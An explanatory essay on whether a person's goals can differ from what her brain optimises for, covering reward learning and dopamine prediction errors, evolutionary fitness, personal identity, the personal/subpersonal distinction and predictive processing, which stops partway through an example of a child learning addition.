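# Can a mind's goals differ from what its brain optimises for?

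## What does it mean to say that a brain optimises for something?

Scientists in several fields describe the brain as an optimiser, meaning a system that pushes some quantity as high or as low as it can. Evolutionary biologists say this quantity is reproductive success, many neuroscientists say it is reward, and others say it is the accuracy of the brain's own predictions. When people say what they want from life, they talk about friends, finding out the truth, or their children being happy, and rarely mention any of these quantities. Philosophers of mind ask whether both descriptions can be true of the same mind. AI researchers face a version of this question, because they train systems with a numerical score and want to know whether the systems come to pursue the score.

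A woman eating pizza with friends would say that she is hungry and likes these people. An evolutionary biologist might add that she likes fat and company because ancestors with these tastes left more descendants than others. Natural selection works over many generations, and it could not change her genes once her life had begun.

The claim that the brain optimises for reward covers timescales from seconds to years. In a British Neuroscience Association (BNA) article, the physiologist Wolfram Schultz compares the brain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine to "little devils in our brain that drive us towards more rewards". In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas describes a more sober version from the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Their "reward hypothesis" is the idea that we can think of everything we mean by an agent's goals and purposes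 as maximising the expected sum of one number that the agent receives.

The claim about prediction concerns the shortest timescale, from moment to moment. According to predictive processing, the woman's brain constantly predicts what her senses will deliver next and changes its connections to reduce the error. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes evolution and prediction as nested loops. A genome is too small to store the vocabulary of a native language or the face of one's mother, so selection favoured brains that could learn such things, and learning then shapes each brain within a single life.

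### Shaping, as-if optimisation and represented goals

Nothing so far contradicts the woman's own account of her evening. It can seem otherwise because "optimises for X" has three meanings, and people can easily switch from one to another partway through an argument.

In the historical sense, a brain optimises for X if selection on X shaped it. "Selection" here covers any process that keeps or strengthens some variants and drops or weakens others according to how they score on X, so it includes learning from reward as well as natural selection. For the evolutionary case, Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that to call a trait an adaptation is to claim that its advantage over the alternatives played a significant part in bringing it about. It isn't enough that people with the trait have a lot of children now. A complete film of the woman's evening would therefore not settle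 the matter, since the evidence lies in the past.

Another meaning is as-if optimisation, where an observer can describe the behaviour as maximising X, whether or not anything in the system represents X. Haas gives the example of neoclassical economics, where the theorist accounts for choices as if the chooser were maximising an internal value function, without claiming anything about what goes on in the head. Such descriptions can be trivial. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out that even a bottle cap arguably has an objective of this sort, which scores 1 for whatever the bottle cap in fact does and 0 for anything else. An as-if description is useful only when it is simpler than a list of the behaviour and predicts new cases correctly.

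In the everyday sense, a system optimises for X when it represents X as a goal and chooses its actions to bring X about. Seeing her friends is a goal of this kind for the woman. If the restaurant is closed, she messages them to suggest another. If they cancel, she may well stay at home, although the pizza would taste the same. Her idea of the outcome explains why she changes her actions when the route to it changes.

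A person can have a goal without behaving as if they maximise it. A gambler may want to be rich more than anything and still lose money every week for thirty years, and no observer would describe his behaviour as maximising wealth. It is also possible for a brain to have been shaped to maximise something, or to behave as if it does, without representing that thing as a goal. This second possibility matters more for the present question, and judging it requires knowing what learning from reward involves.

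### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how a learner can improve its behaviour by trial and error, and neuroscientists have borrowed it as a theory of how animals learn. At each moment the learner is in some *state*, which for a mouse might be "in the cage, with a tone sounding". It takes an *action*, the state changes, and it receives a *reward signal*, which is a number that the learning process uses to strengthen or weaken what the learner does. Reward in this sense need not feel good. The learner's *policy* is its rule for which action to take in each state, and its *value function* estimates the total reward to expect from each state onward.

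Reward and value often differ. In Haas's example, drinking a cup of coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high value because it leads to the coffee.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, add two warnings about applying the scheme to animals. First, psychologists use "reward" for objects and events, such as a slice of pizza, whereas in the theory it is a number that corresponds to a signal produced by neurons. Second, the "environment" that supplies this number includes part of the animal's own body, because all of an animal's reward signals arise inside it. The theory's "agent" is therefore only part of the mouse, and it would be rash to assume that this part is the mouse's mind.

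In learning of this kind, it can be hard to tell which choice led to a result. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. If a rat takes a wrong turn early in a maze and hits a dead end many steps later, the dead end doesn't show which turn was the mistake. One solution is to learn a value for every position in the maze, so that the rat can judge each step immediately by whether it leads somewhere better or worse than expected.

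The temporal-difference method does this by checking the learner's estimates against one another. If V(s) is the total reward to expect from state s onward, it ought to equal the reward that arrives on leaving s plus the value of the next state, s′. Any mismatch is an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward signal, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The quantity δ is the *reward prediction error*. The learner corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of the error, so that V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ, and it can use the same error to strengthen or weaken the action it has just taken. Haas explains the method's appeal with a weather forecast. Suppose Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and Tuesday's gives 60%. The forecaster can revise the method behind Monday's figure on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday.

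de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk by a philosopher at the University of Michigan, applies the formula to a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. It helps to follow such a mouse over several trials. Let the cheese give a reward signal of 1, let α be one half, and leave out discounting (γ = 1). The tone comes without warning, so treat the silence before it as worth 0. On the fifth trial the experimenter withholds the cheese.

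| Trial | Value of the tone beforehand | δ when the tone starts | δ when the cheese is due | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.88 | +0.88 | +0.12 | 0.94 |
| 5 (no cheese) | 0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 | 0.47 |

On the first trial the cheese is completely unexpected, so the error when it appears is 1 (1 + 0 − 0). By the second trial the tone has a value of 0.5, so the error at the cheese falls to 0.5 (1 + 0 − 0.5) and an error of 0.5 appears at the start of the tone (0 + 0.5 − 0). With more trials, nearly all of the error moves to the start of the tone. When the cheese fails to appear, the error at that moment is strongly negative and the tone loses half its value.

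The learner in this theory maximises total reward, not the prediction error δ, which shrinks towards zero at the cheese as the predictions improve. δ also contains no information about cheese, since a drink of water that produced the same reward signal would give the same values.

### The dopamine finding

The table is close to what Schultz saw in monkeys. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compiled recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrain of alert animals. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came at the light instead, and the juice, now fully expected, produced none. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing fell well below its usual rate when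 the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons behaved in these ways.

The same cells responded similarly to a piece of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal guided only by this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They concluded that other parts of the brain must keep track of what the reward was.

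The formula also explains an older result that psychologists call blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and δ is zero. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Steinberg and colleagues turned this into a causal test. During such an experiment, they used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in rats, supplying the missing error, and the rats learned about the added cue.

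Later work has repeatedly confirmed the resemblance but also narrowed it. Dudhabhate and Costa count it among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect the field to improve the theory greatly or drop it, because many dopamine neurons do not follow the pattern and dopamine also supports learning without reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a separate dopamine signal in mice that tracks how unexpected a movement is, regardless of reward. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave thirsty mice a tone followed by sugar water. Mice that waited ten minutes between trials learned in about 9 trials, while mice that waited one minute took 94. Both groups therefore needed about the same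 total time, which is not what a rule that updates by a fixed fraction per trial, like the one in the table, predicts. So it is safer to say that δ describes one signal in some pathways than that it is the law by which brains learn.

Even if we accept the finding in full, it is mainly about how dopamine shapes the brain. A burst of dopamine can change the connections that led to it whether or not the monkey has any notion of reward. The phrase "little devils" implies much more, since devils want things. The value function is a harder case, because a brain that stores V does carry an estimate of future reward. Haas reports that neuroeconomists, who study choice by measuring the brain, think the brain really assigns such values to its options. Philosophers would place that estimate at the *subpersonal* level, which covers what parts of a person do, and what the woman wants from her evening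 at the *personal* level. An estimate of reward in one of her circuits may or may not mean that she wants reward.

### The gap between fitness and what organisms pursue

The gap is easier to see with evolution, though researchers have argued about it. In the 1980s some treated people as striving for fitness, adjusting their behaviour to leave as many descendants as circumstances allow. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), the founders of evolutionary psychology, gave the classic reply in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Their reason, also quoted in the reference entry *Adaptation Executors*, is that natural selection cannot tailor a particular organism's behaviour to its particular situation. It can only leave behind mechanisms that did well on average in the past. A taste for fat was a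 good guide when calories were scarce, and it still influences what people eat in a pizzeria, where calories are plentiful. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), a preprint on what makes something an agent, frames the point as one about timing, saying that while these mechanisms run, they follow their own logic and do not track the criterion that produced them.

A chess computer only executes instructions, but this is how it finds strong positions. Its instructions include a calculation of how good each position is, and when that score changes, it chooses a different move. A sceptic could argue that executing adaptations is likewise how a brain maximises fitness. But the taste for fat includes no estimate of descendants, and it has stayed the same even though cheap pizza has changed how it affects people's health.

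Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a monk who swears an oath of celibacy, using a brain that selection shaped for reproduction to decide against reproducing. But a monk's celibacy may help his relatives reproduce. Micheletti and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, studied a population in which parents send some sons to monasteries, and found that men with a brother who was a monk had more children. They think the practice may serve the parents' inclusive fitness, a measure that counts offspring produced through relatives, partly because a monk does not compete for the family's wealth. *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits* disputes this, objecting among other things that one of the comparisons switches from number of children to wives' age at first birth. A reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and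 evolutionary models*, narrows the sample to 134 first-born men with exactly one younger brother and still finds that those whose brother is a monk had 1.59 times as many children, though the small sample makes the margin of error wide.

Which side is right matters little here. If the critics are right, the monk is a clear case of a brain acting against the quantity that shaped it. If Micheletti and colleagues are right, an observer can describe the family as maximising inclusive fitness, even though the monk may be thinking about salvation and his parents about the farm. That would arguably be the better illustration, because shaping and as-if optimisation would both be present without a matching represented goal.

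Why would selection produce creatures that care about other things, when caring about fitness directly would seem so much more efficient? Singh and colleagues have an answer in terms of reward. They picture two searches, one inside the other. Within a life, the learner searches for a good policy, guided by its reward function, the built-in rule that determines which events produce how much reward signal. Across lives, evolution amounts to a search over reward functions. The best one, r*, is whichever gives the highest expected fitness:

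r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where h is the whole history of a learner that lives with a given reward function, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E averages over the environments the learner might find itself in. Nothing in this definition requires r* to resemble F, and in their simulations it did not.

In one of these simulations, a forager lives on a grid of nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the forager can detect it only from the same square. Once the forager eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. A forager rewarded only for eating ate about one worm on average. It got stuck because the model it planned with led it to expect food where it had found food before. A forager that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function found led to about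 409, and it gave far more weight to doing things the forager had not done recently (0.99) than to eating (0.15). In another simulation, food appeared only in the second half of life, and the best reward function rewarded the learner for opening boxes, so it had in effect played with them before they held any food.

Singh and colleagues built in the forager's blind spot and included a novelty term among the options, so we can't infer much about animals from the size of these differences. The reason for the differences generalises better. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a creature that fully understood how the world works would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. A creature without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as eating and sex. On this account, sex and childhood play are both "merely predictors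 of evolutionary success", and the pleasure of pizza with friends would be another.

Selection on X can therefore shape a mind that never represents X, and as-if descriptions are too easy to produce to settle what anything wants, so neither is generally enough to infer a goal. The inference might still hold for reward, which differs from natural selection in ways that could matter. Natural selection acts across generations, whereas the reward signal arises inside the woman's own brain, can change it within an evening, and leaves estimates of future reward that help to steer what she does next. Prediction, if the theory is right, also happens there continuously. Suppose that reward, or accurate prediction, has shaped her brain, and that an observer can correctly describe the brain's behaviour as maximising it. Does it follow from how such a brain works that this is what she herself represents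 and acts to get, when she believes that she came to see her friends?

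## Is a person identical to the reward-driven processes in their brain?

If the woman in the pizzeria simply is her brain, there seems to be a short route from neuroscience to what she wants:

1. She is her brain.
2. Her brain maximises reward.
3. So she maximises reward.
4. So reward is what she wants, whatever she may say about her friends.

The third line follows from the first two, as long as the words keep the same meaning. This is an application of Leibniz's law, which says that if A and B are the same thing, then whatever is true of A is true of B. For example, if the woman's dentist is the best cook in her street, and the dentist has a cold, then the best cook in her street has a cold.

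But the meaning of "her brain" shifts here. People who say that a person is her brain mean the whole organ, whereas the evidence about reward comes mostly from particular circuits, especially the dopamine neurons of the midbrain and the areas they send signals to. In Schultz and colleagues' account, other parts of the brain keep track of what the reward was. If the woman is her whole brain, she is those other parts too, including the ones that recognise her friends. Circuits in her brainstem also adjust her breathing to keep the carbon dioxide in her blood near a set level, but nobody concludes that a steady level of carbon dioxide is her goal for the evening.

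A defender could reply that reward differs from breathing because it trains the rest of the brain, including the circuits that recognise friends. The claim that the brain maximises reward would then apply to the whole organ again, but only in the historical or as-if sense of "maximises". In those senses, it may be true of a person's brain and so, if she is her brain, of her, but we couldn't infer from it what she wants. For example, a sleeper turns over many times in a night, which relieves the pressure on her skin. The whole person turns over, and an observer could describe her as keeping that pressure low, but she has no such aim.

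The defender needs a stronger premise, that her brain represents reward as a goal and chooses actions to bring it about. If that is true and she is her brain, then she wants reward. But this premise is nearly the same as the conclusion, and recordings of dopamine neurons don't establish it.

### The argument in reverse

Someone who dislikes this conclusion might argue the other way: "My brain seeks reward. I seek my friends' company, not reward. So I am not my brain." This argument also relies on Leibniz's law, which says that two things can't be identical if something is true of one and false of the other.

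Suppose a man in a bar wants to avoid his new landlord, whom he has never met, but has no wish to avoid the stranger beside him. The stranger could still be the landlord. Concluding from the man's wishes that they are different people would be an example of what philosophers call the masked-man fallacy, named after a puzzle about someone who knows a man well but fails to recognise him behind a mask. Whether a report of what someone wants, believes or knows is true depends on how that person thinks of the thing in question, so replacing one name with another can make a true report false, even if both names refer to the same thing.

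If two names refer to the same person, either can be used to say who wants something. If the landlord wants his rent, and the landlord is Mr Shah, then Mr Shah wants his rent. Swapping the words that come after "wants" or "seeks" may not be safe, and this is where the reversed argument goes wrong. "My brain seeks reward" is an observer's description, which identifies what the brain goes after by the signal it sets off. "I don't seek reward" is the woman's report in her own terms. If seeing her friends sets off the signal, a neuroscientist can truthfully say that she is going to the restaurant in pursuit of a source of reward, and she can truthfully say of the same trip that she is thinking only of her friends.

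The reversed argument becomes valid if "seeks reward" means the same thing in both sentences. If her brain represents reward as a goal and she does not, then she and her brain are two different things. But this version requires both the same strong premise about the brain as before and that she know her own goals well enough to rule reward out. If she is identical to her brain, they have the same goals, but we can't infer from identity alone what those goals are.

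### What a person might be

It is also far from obvious that she is her brain. Philosophers have long asked what would happen if surgeons could transplant brains. Suppose a surgeon moved the woman's brain into another body, and the patient woke up remembering the pizza and asking after her friends. Many people feel that the woman would now be in the new body, which suggests that she goes where her brain goes.

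Jeff McMahan defends a view close to this in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He holds that each of us is an embodied mind, and that we continue to exist as long as enough of the same brain survives in working order to be capable of consciousness. This view is the most favourable one for arguing from the brain to the person, but "enough of the brain" need not include every circuit. The dopamine neurons might belong to the part that makes a person who she is, or they might only support that part, as her heart does. If they only support it, the argument from reward depends on cells that are not part of her.

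Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that we are living organisms. A human animal is sitting in the woman's chair, and since it has a working brain, it can presumably think. If she were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair. It seems simpler to say that she is the animal. Her brain is then one of her organs, so she is not identical to it.

The animal view leaves open whether she has an interest in reward, because an animal sometimes does what its organs do. She digests the pizza if her stomach does, but she isn't the size of a fist just because her stomach is. Someone who holds this view must therefore decide whether pursuing reward is more like digesting or more like being the size of a fist, which the view itself doesn't settle.

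A third tradition, going back to John Locke, defines a person by their psychology. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person on Monday to the same person on Friday. He imagines a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars. Parfit thought this was about as good as ordinary survival, and that whether the copy was really the same person was an empty question. Anyone who says the traveller survives has to accept that people are not identical to their brains, since the brain on Mars is new.

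In the woman's case, this view emphasises lasting goals. On Monday she planned to see her friends, and on Friday she carried out the plan. A reward signal may have strengthened the plan without being a link in the chain. But if years of reward had taught her to want reward, that desire would also be a link.

Cleeveley (2024) is unwilling to choose between the animal and the Lockean person, because it seems true both that he would survive the teleporter and that he would still exist in a persistent vegetative state. He instead accepts that there are two thinkers in the same place, a person and an animal, and that the word "I" is ambiguous between them. Both would presumably rely on the same brain, though, so having two thinkers doesn't clarify what either of them wants.

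### Dennett's two levels

Philosophers developed these theories mainly to explain when a person survives, so it isn't surprising that the theories barely cover her goals. Daniel Dennett offered a more useful tool in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), where he distinguished explanations of people, their sensations and their activities from explanations at "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". In his example, we can say that someone is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that the pain made her pull her hand away. Dennett thought we can say no more than this in the vocabulary of persons, and that any other sort of explanation has to be about the nerves.

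We can explain at both levels why the woman in the pizza example messaged her friends when she found the restaurant closed. At the personal level, she wanted to see them and believed they were already on their way. At the subpersonal level, her brain registered a negative prediction error and then selected an action with a higher estimated value. Philosophers disagree about how the two explanations are related.

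Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends what she takes to be Dennett's original view, that the personal level stands on its own. On this view, we make sense of people by their reasons. If you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, we know what difference your thought made, because you would have got on a different bus if you had thought differently. Hornsby sees no further question about how thinking affects what people do.

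The gas laws explain how a volume of gas behaves, and the theory of its molecules explains the same behaviour at a lower level. Hornsby thinks that a person's reasons can't be explained at a lower level in this way, because once we describe only brain states and events in the nervous system, we are no longer describing the person. She therefore denies that the distinction between a person and their brain processes is just one between a whole and its parts. A gas and its molecules are also a whole and its parts, but we don't explain what either does by giving its reasons.

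If Hornsby is right, anyone who moves from "her brain maximises reward" to "she wants reward" has changed the subject. Her view is persuasive about what it takes to understand an action, but less so as a reason to ignore the brain when we ask which desires someone has. If a drug that acted on the woman's dopamine system took away her interest in seeing anyone, its effect would be relevant to why she stayed at home, even though it would not give her a reason to stay there.

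Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, connects the personal and subpersonal levels as whole and parts. She begins with a broken window, which can be explained "horizontally" by earlier events, such as someone throwing a stone, or "vertically" by the make-up of the glass, which accounts for the way it shatters. Everyday explanations by beliefs and desires are horizontal because they describe what led up to the action. Subpersonal psychology is vertical and explains what a person can do by what her parts can do.

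Drayson stresses that this distinction is between kinds of explanation, so it doesn't automatically give us two kinds of state. In a later survey, *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson points out that philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and William Lycan identify a person's beliefs and desires with functional states of her subsystems. On their view, explanations at different levels can refer to the same state. The woman's desire to see her friends could then also be a state of some circuit, and so could a desire for reward, if she has one. Hornsby's reading rules this out, but on Drayson's it depends on further argument and evidence.

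Dänzer, in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023), accepts much of this but thinks that Drayson draws the line in the wrong place. Some theories of language describe a sequence of processes in specialised systems that leads a hearer to represent what a speaker said. These explanations are horizontal because they cite a sequence of events, yet they are clearly subpersonal. We also can't draw the line by whether a sentence's subject is a person or a part of one. "Paul is in such-and-such a neural state" has Paul as its grammatical subject, but it belongs with the neuroscience.

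Dänzer's solution is to classify statements by what they are "transparently about", meaning what anyone who fully understands a statement can see that it is about. A statement is at the personal level if it is transparently about someone's mental events or intentional actions, such as "She wants to see her friends". It is at the subpersonal level if it is transparently about someone's parts or internal organisation, such as "Her visual system computes the depth of the table". A statement can also be partly personal and partly subpersonal, as when someone says that a stored representation realises her belief.

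This helps to show where the argument from reward goes wrong. "She maximises reward" looks like a personal-level statement because its subject is a person, but reward here is a signal inside her, so the sentence resembles the one about Paul's neural state. The argument moves from the subpersonal to the personal level only in its final line, when "wants" replaces "maximises". Dänzer deliberately leaves open whether a personal and a subpersonal statement might be about the same thing, so he doesn't rule out this move, but anyone who makes it still has to give a reason for it.

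*Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that Dennett's 1969 book supports both sides. He sounds like Hornsby on pain, because he thinks that we abandon the subject of pain when we turn to the nerves, but more like Fodor on reasons. According to Dennett, what makes something my real reason for an action is that one of the information-processing events that cause the action has that reason as its content. Seeing her friends was therefore the woman's real reason for coming if an event with that content helped to bring her to the restaurant. A signal that strengthened the connections involved would make reward a real reason only if it also had reward as its content and helped to bring her there.

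In *Constructing Persons*, Westfall proposes another way to decide what belongs to the person. A psychological state is personal if it corresponds to a kind that folk psychology recognises. Folk psychology is our everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, desires, hopes and so on. An estimate of future reward would then count as the person's if it corresponded to something like a desire or an expectation. Rising and falling with reward would not be enough to make the estimate a desire.

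### Can part of a brain want something?

Neuroscientists often write as though parts of the brain had wants, and Schultz's "little devils" are an unusually vivid example. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to this practice. In a passage that Drayson quotes, they write, "It makes no sense to ascribe psychological predicates (or their negations) to the brain". They call the error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. The fallacy is to describe a part in terms that make sense only for the whole.

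As the words in brackets indicate, Bennett and Hacker think that "her brain wants reward" and "her brain does not want reward" are both nonsense, like saying that her liver is or isn't married. They are not claiming that brains happen to lack desires, as a stone does. If they are right, neither the identity argument nor the reversed argument can use the stronger premise about the brain's goals.

One weakness of the charge is that it assumes the brain is only a part of the woman. Someone who believes that she is her brain, or close to it, will reply that the brain is what wants to see her friends, so there is no larger whole to confuse it with. Bennett and Hacker would answer that we learn to apply words like "want" to living creatures that move about and react to things, which brains in skulls do not. This is a serious point about how the words got their meaning, but it doesn't settle whether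 scientists may extend them to brains.

Dennett thinks we may use psychological words to describe parts of the brain. Bennett and Hacker draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who allowed us to say that something sees or hears if it is a human being or behaves like one. Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things similar enough to guessing, deciding and jumping to conclusions to justify stretching the ordinary words. Drayson explains that we can't infer that hydrogen and oxygen atoms are wet from the fact that water is wet, but that there is no fallacy in using the same word for a whole and its parts if the parts resemble the whole in the relevant way.

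A separate worry is that if we explain how the woman wants things by saying that something in her head wants things, we then have to explain that inner creature's wants, perhaps by a still smaller one inside it. Philosophers call the inner creature a homunculus, or "little man". Drayson credits the psychologist Fred Attneave with seeing, in 1961, that homunculi are harmless if each is simpler than the one it helps to explain. A team of limited agents can account for an ability that none of them has. We can then break up each agent the same way, until the remaining jobs are so simple that a mechanism can do them and we no longer need psychological words.

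We can try this on the woman's choice between two restaurants. One component estimates how much reward to expect from each, and another compares the estimates. Once the food arrives, a third calculates how far the result differs from the estimate. These components still sound a little like clerks in an office. But the third only calculates δ, the reward prediction error, and a group of neurons can signal the answer by firing faster or slower, with nothing like a clerk involved.

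So Dennett can defend talk of little agents in the brain, but his defence doesn't help show that the woman wants reward. The agents are acceptable only because they are simpler than she is and "want" things in a stretched sense. A circuit might "want" reward in the sense that it strengthens whatever came before a reward signal. The woman wants, in the ordinary sense, to see her friends, because she has that outcome in mind and plans for it. If we say that she wants reward because her circuit does, we switch from the stretched sense to the ordinary one without giving a reason.

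### What if there is no personal level?

All of this assumes there is a personal level and that the woman's goals belong to it. The philosopher Robert Rupert doubts that such a level exists. He finds none in cognitive science, and thinks philosophers who respect the science should stop relying on one.

The idea of a personal level is hard to define. In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert collects twelve features that philosophers have treated as signs that a state is personal-level, such as being conscious, belonging to the whole organism, giving reasons for action, or occurring in an agent whose thoughts are rationally coherent. He argues that a list of differences doesn't establish a separate level of reality, since statues and train cars also differ in many ways and nobody assigns them to separate levels.

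Rupert's main argument is about how scientists choose between theories. In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, he argues that they build models to fit measurable data, and says he has found no case in which they gave up the better model of some data because it clashed with what philosophers thought they knew about persons. He is opposing the view that we already know from common sense or introspection that people perceive, want and decide, and that the job of cognitive science is to find the underlying mechanisms.

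To test this, Rupert looks at a study by Hakwan Lau and colleagues (2007). Its title contains the words "experienced", "intention" and "action", so one would expect the personal level to appear there if it appears anywhere. The experimenters asked people to press a button whenever they liked and then to mark on a clock either when they had first intended to press it or when they had pressed it. They used a magnetic pulse to disrupt a brain area involved in preparing movements, either at the moment of the press or 200 milliseconds afterwards. Compared with a sham pulse, this made the reported time of the intention 9 to 16 milliseconds earlier and the reported time of the movement 9 to 14 milliseconds later.

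Surprisingly, a pulse after the press makes people report intending it earlier and moving later. Lau and colleagues suggested that the brain estimates the time of an event by combining several signals and giving less weight to unreliable ones. In their model, the pulse adds noise to signals that come late in the series used to time the intention, so that estimate moves earlier. The same signals come early in the series used to time the movement, so that estimate moves later. Rupert argues that the whole model consists of states interacting at one level, with no separate place for the person who intended to press the button.

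Nicholas Shea, whom Rupert quotes, argues that explaining experiments on reward does require referring to the person. In one kind of study, adults choose between symbols on a screen to win money, and a temporal-difference model describes what their brains compute. Shea points out that these people behave as they do because they have understood the instructions and want the money. Their choices are voluntary actions, and the model offers a subpersonal explanation of them. Rupert answers that once scientists have models of understanding instructions, those models won't contain a personal level either. His prediction may turn out to be true, but for now an explanation of why participants stay and make their choices will probably include their wish to win money.

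Even if Rupert is right, the woman still has goals. He insists that he isn't denying that beliefs, desires or conscious experiences exist. If they do, he expects them to appear in scientific models alongside the processes that philosophers call subpersonal. He calls this picture of the mind "flattened from above".

Rupert illustrates this with research on snacks. Some people say they prefer fruit but, when they have to sort words and pictures very quickly, find it easier to group sugary snacks with pleasant things. Citing work by Marco Perugini (2005), Rupert reports that such people seem more likely to pick a sugary snack when offered a choice. Perugini's statistical model treats both the stated preference and the quick response as causes of behaviour, without assigning the first to the person and the second to her brain. In a similar experiment on smoking, each also significantly changed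 the other's influence, but this effect wasn't significant in the snack experiment.

When a person's stated preference and her quick responses disagree, Rupert treats neither as her true self. He tentatively identifies the self with the whole cognitive system, a loosely connected set of mechanisms that produces one answer to a questionnaire and another when there is a bowl of sweets on the table. On this view, neither her reward circuit nor her stated reasons automatically show what she really wants. Other philosophers would say that a desire is her own only if she endorses it, but Rupert's account doesn't require this.

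Rupert also describes someone who says he went to music school because he has always loved music. The real cause may have been that part of his mind associated being a musician with being attractive. Or the hope of being attractive may have made him think of music school, and he may then have chosen it because it fitted the story he tells about himself. In that case, his stated reason was one of the causes. The woman could also be wrong, or partly right, about why she went out for pizza, and we would have to look at what changes her behaviour to find out.

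Rupert's argument would probably not persuade Hornsby. She could reply that a model that predicts when people press buttons was never meant to show why pressing one made sense to them, so the person's absence from it is unsurprising. Rupert concedes that his argument has little force for philosophers who don't think the study of the mind has to be constrained by science. He is arguing against the larger group who accept that constraint but still treat the personal level as separate.

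On the flattened view, the woman in the pizzeria's wish to see her friends and her brain's estimate of future reward are side by side in one system. The estimate could be something she wants or only part of what causes her to want things, depending on what it represents and whether she can use it in her thinking.

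## Is what a brain computes the same as what the person believes?

The same question arises about beliefs. According to predictive processing, the woman's brain is always predicting the signals that will arrive from her eyes, ears and skin. Yet she believes that one of her friends is running late, which is a belief about her friend, not about those signals. Either the theory is wrong about her brain, or a brain that works by predicting sensory signals can also give her beliefs about friends and trains.

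### How a predictive brain would work

Suppose a person reaches for a water jug she thinks is full. In the theory that Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum explain in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), the brain uses its best current model of the situation to generate a stream of predictions, which pass down towards the areas that receive signals from the senses. One prediction might be that the jug will feel like it weighs 2 kilograms. But the jug is half empty and feels like 1 kilogram. The difference between signal and prediction, an error of −1 kilogram, passes back up, and the brain changes its model to reduce the error.

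How much the model changes depends on *precision*, which is how reliable the brain takes each source to be. For a single quantity such as weight, a simple version of the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (signal − old estimate)

Here w is the precision of the signal divided by the combined precision of the signal and the prediction. If the signal and the prediction are equally precise, w is 0.5 and the new estimate is 1.5 kilograms. If the signal is three times as precise as the prediction, w is 0.75 and the new estimate is 1.25 kilograms. If the prediction is far more precise than the signal, w is close to 0, and her brain goes on predicting a full jug whatever signal comes from her hand.

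This looks like the rule for learning from reward, with w in place of the learning rate α. But the error here is in predicting sensory input, whether or not that input benefits her. The full theory has many layers, each predicting the activity of the one below, so the top layer might represent jugs and friends, and the bottom layer pressure and edges.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed these ideas into a much more general claim, the *free-energy principle*. It says that living things act and perceive in ways that keep their surprise low. "Surprise" is a technical term for how improbable a sensation s is according to the organism's model m:

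surprise = −log p(s | m)

With base-2 logarithms, a sensation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. An organism could not calculate surprise directly, because it would need to know all the hidden causes of its sensations. It therefore minimises *free energy*, which is never smaller than the surprise.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the free-energy principle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, explains that the principle goes beyond earlier theories of the predictive brain because action must also minimise free energy. When the woman raises her arm to call a waiter, her brain first predicts the signals it would receive from her muscles and joints if the arm were already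 up. The actual signals don't match this prediction, and reflexes remove the error by contracting the muscles until they do.

### A child learns to add

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people learn addition partly by predicting what they will hear, though he apologises for oversimplifying. For example, a child hears her teacher say "three plus three is", pause, and then say "six". The first time, her brain predicts the last word badly. Over a year the teacher goes through hundreds of sums, and a brain that has learned to add will predict the answers better than one that has tried to memorise the sounds.

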